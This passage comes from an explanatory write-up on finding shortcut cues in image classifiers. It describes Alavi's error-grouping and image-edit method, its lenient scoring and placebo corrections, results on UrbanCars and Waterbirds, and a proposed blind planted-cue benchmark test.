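The contrast is large partly because some of the held-out pictures came from data in which the cue no longer matched the label. UrbanCars balances its validation set so that neither cue predicts the type of car. In the harder version of Spawrious, a collection of dog pictures in which breed correlates with location, the held-out pictures came from the training distribution and showed only familiar locations. The model made at most five errors per class, and the mix of locations was about the same among difficult pictures and those it classified confidently.

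Grouping a model's errors can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut caused enough of them, and in-distribution data may contain too few such errors. A generic shifted dataset could help, even if its average score is hard to interpret, because it may contain many more images on which the shortcut fails.

### Proposing cues and testing them with edits

Alavi's full method, MD-PEEL, goes from errors to a named cue without asking a person to interpret the groups:

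1. A vision-language model describes the difficult and confident pictures, and CLIP scores them for concepts that are more common in one group.
2. Language models turn the differences into hypotheses about the context, such as "a seaside setting", and discard those that describe the object itself.
3. Edits remove each suspected cue from confident pictures and add it to difficult ones.
4. The method confirms a hypothesis if these edits change the model's score by more than "null" edits do. The null edits change something that should not matter, such as brightness.

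Alavi fixed a list of keywords for each known shortcut beforehand and counted a hypothesis as correct if it contained one of them. On the first of three runs, the method found the known shortcuts in two of five datasets under a strict rule and in four of five under a lenient rule that ignored plural endings. The strict rule excluded "watermarks" because the list had only the singular. The lenient score more fairly measures whether the method found the cue. Neither rule counted "coastal" or "waterfront", although both describe a background.

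Other features of the experiment made success easier. The instruction for describing pictures asked about the background and "any visible text or watermark", which covers two of the planted cues. For three of the datasets, a language model matched each hypothesis to a short list of edits that included the correct ones, such as swapping the background or removing the watermark. Alavi acknowledges that this tests selection from known options, not discovery of new edits.

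The test in the fourth step was also too lenient at first. It rejected none of the 89 first-round hypotheses it could test, and it confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, edits that kept the cue the same, such as exchanging one water background for another. This was probably because any large edit to a picture with an unusually high score tends to lower that score. When Alavi added placebos to the null edits, the test confirmed none of the placebos and still confirmed all the real cues from the first round. Alavi made this correction after the main results were known.

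The method did worse when image generators had to make the edits. Only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the true background, and none of the three editors Alavi tried could reliably add or remove a watermark. Generated edits also helped less than exact ones when used for retraining. On UrbanCars, accuracy on the worst group of pictures was 20.0% after ordinary training, 72.0% after training with generated edits and 94.1% with exact ones. The captioning model had about seven billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so current models might propose and edit cues more reliably.

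A more open-ended search failed. Alavi trained a second network to generate edits that would change the classifier's answers, and used CLIP to check that the object was still recognisable. The network often painted over the object, and in two experiments CLIP accepted 79% and 92% of the edits that altered the object. With a perfect check, the search found no significant cue in Waterbirds or UrbanCars, although swapping the backgrounds changed 13% and 23% of the classifier's predictions. In a language task, the mistake-driven method confirmed only stylistic features, although the final test targeted known shortcuts based on sentence structure.

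By contrast, searching through a list of edits can be very effective when the list includes the right ones. Alavi added a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating to pictures of cats and dogs, each matching the label 95% of the time. Edits from such a list revealed all four in every run, roughly in order of their influence on the model.

With eight planted cues, however, a test that counted only changed answers found nothing in three of five runs. Each edit changed one cue, and the other seven usually kept the answer the same. Measuring changes in the model's score instead of its answers revealed all eight. A generic benchmark could have the same problem, since it normally records only whether answers are right. If a shift breaks one of many redundant cues, accuracy may barely change, even though the model relies on shortcuts throughout.

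Even with better software, search methods will still need some outside information. Alavi cites earlier work showing that two causal models can produce identical training data but differ in which feature will stay reliable. A search method needs edits, several data sources or some other assumption to tell such models apart.

### Planting a cue and testing blind

To test directly whether generic benchmarks can detect unanticipated shortcuts, researchers would plant a cue in the training data and give the trained model to people who do not know about the cue. Those people would run a generic suite and judge from the scores whether the model relies on a shortcut. None of the planted-cue experiments described here did this. Alavi knew which cues to look for and measured success on groups of pictures defined by those cues.

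An experiment by Zech and colleagues comes closest to showing that a generic test can detect an unanticipated shortcut. They varied pneumonia rates between hospitals to link hospital with disease, trained four networks with this link and one without it, and tested all five at a third hospital, in Indiana, without targeting any visual feature. AUC fell by 0.10 to 0.26 for the four networks trained with the link and by 0.007 for the other. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the link and knew which networks were trained with it. It was also the kind of shortcut that a test at a new hospital is best suited to catch.

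A blind study would need matched models trained without the planted cue, to show how often testers raise a false alarm. It would also need several kinds of cue, because the result could depend heavily on which one was chosen. In Alavi's pictures of cats and dogs, the animals alone supported about 73% accuracy, while the network that used the planted cues reached 99.2% on in-distribution data. Moderate blur would leave the border and the tint largely intact, so this network might outperform one that ignored the cues on blurred pictures. It would probably do worse on new photographs without the cues. The network could therefore score well on a suite that tested only blurred pictures, even though its accuracy was 0% on the worst group of pictures in Alavi's own test.
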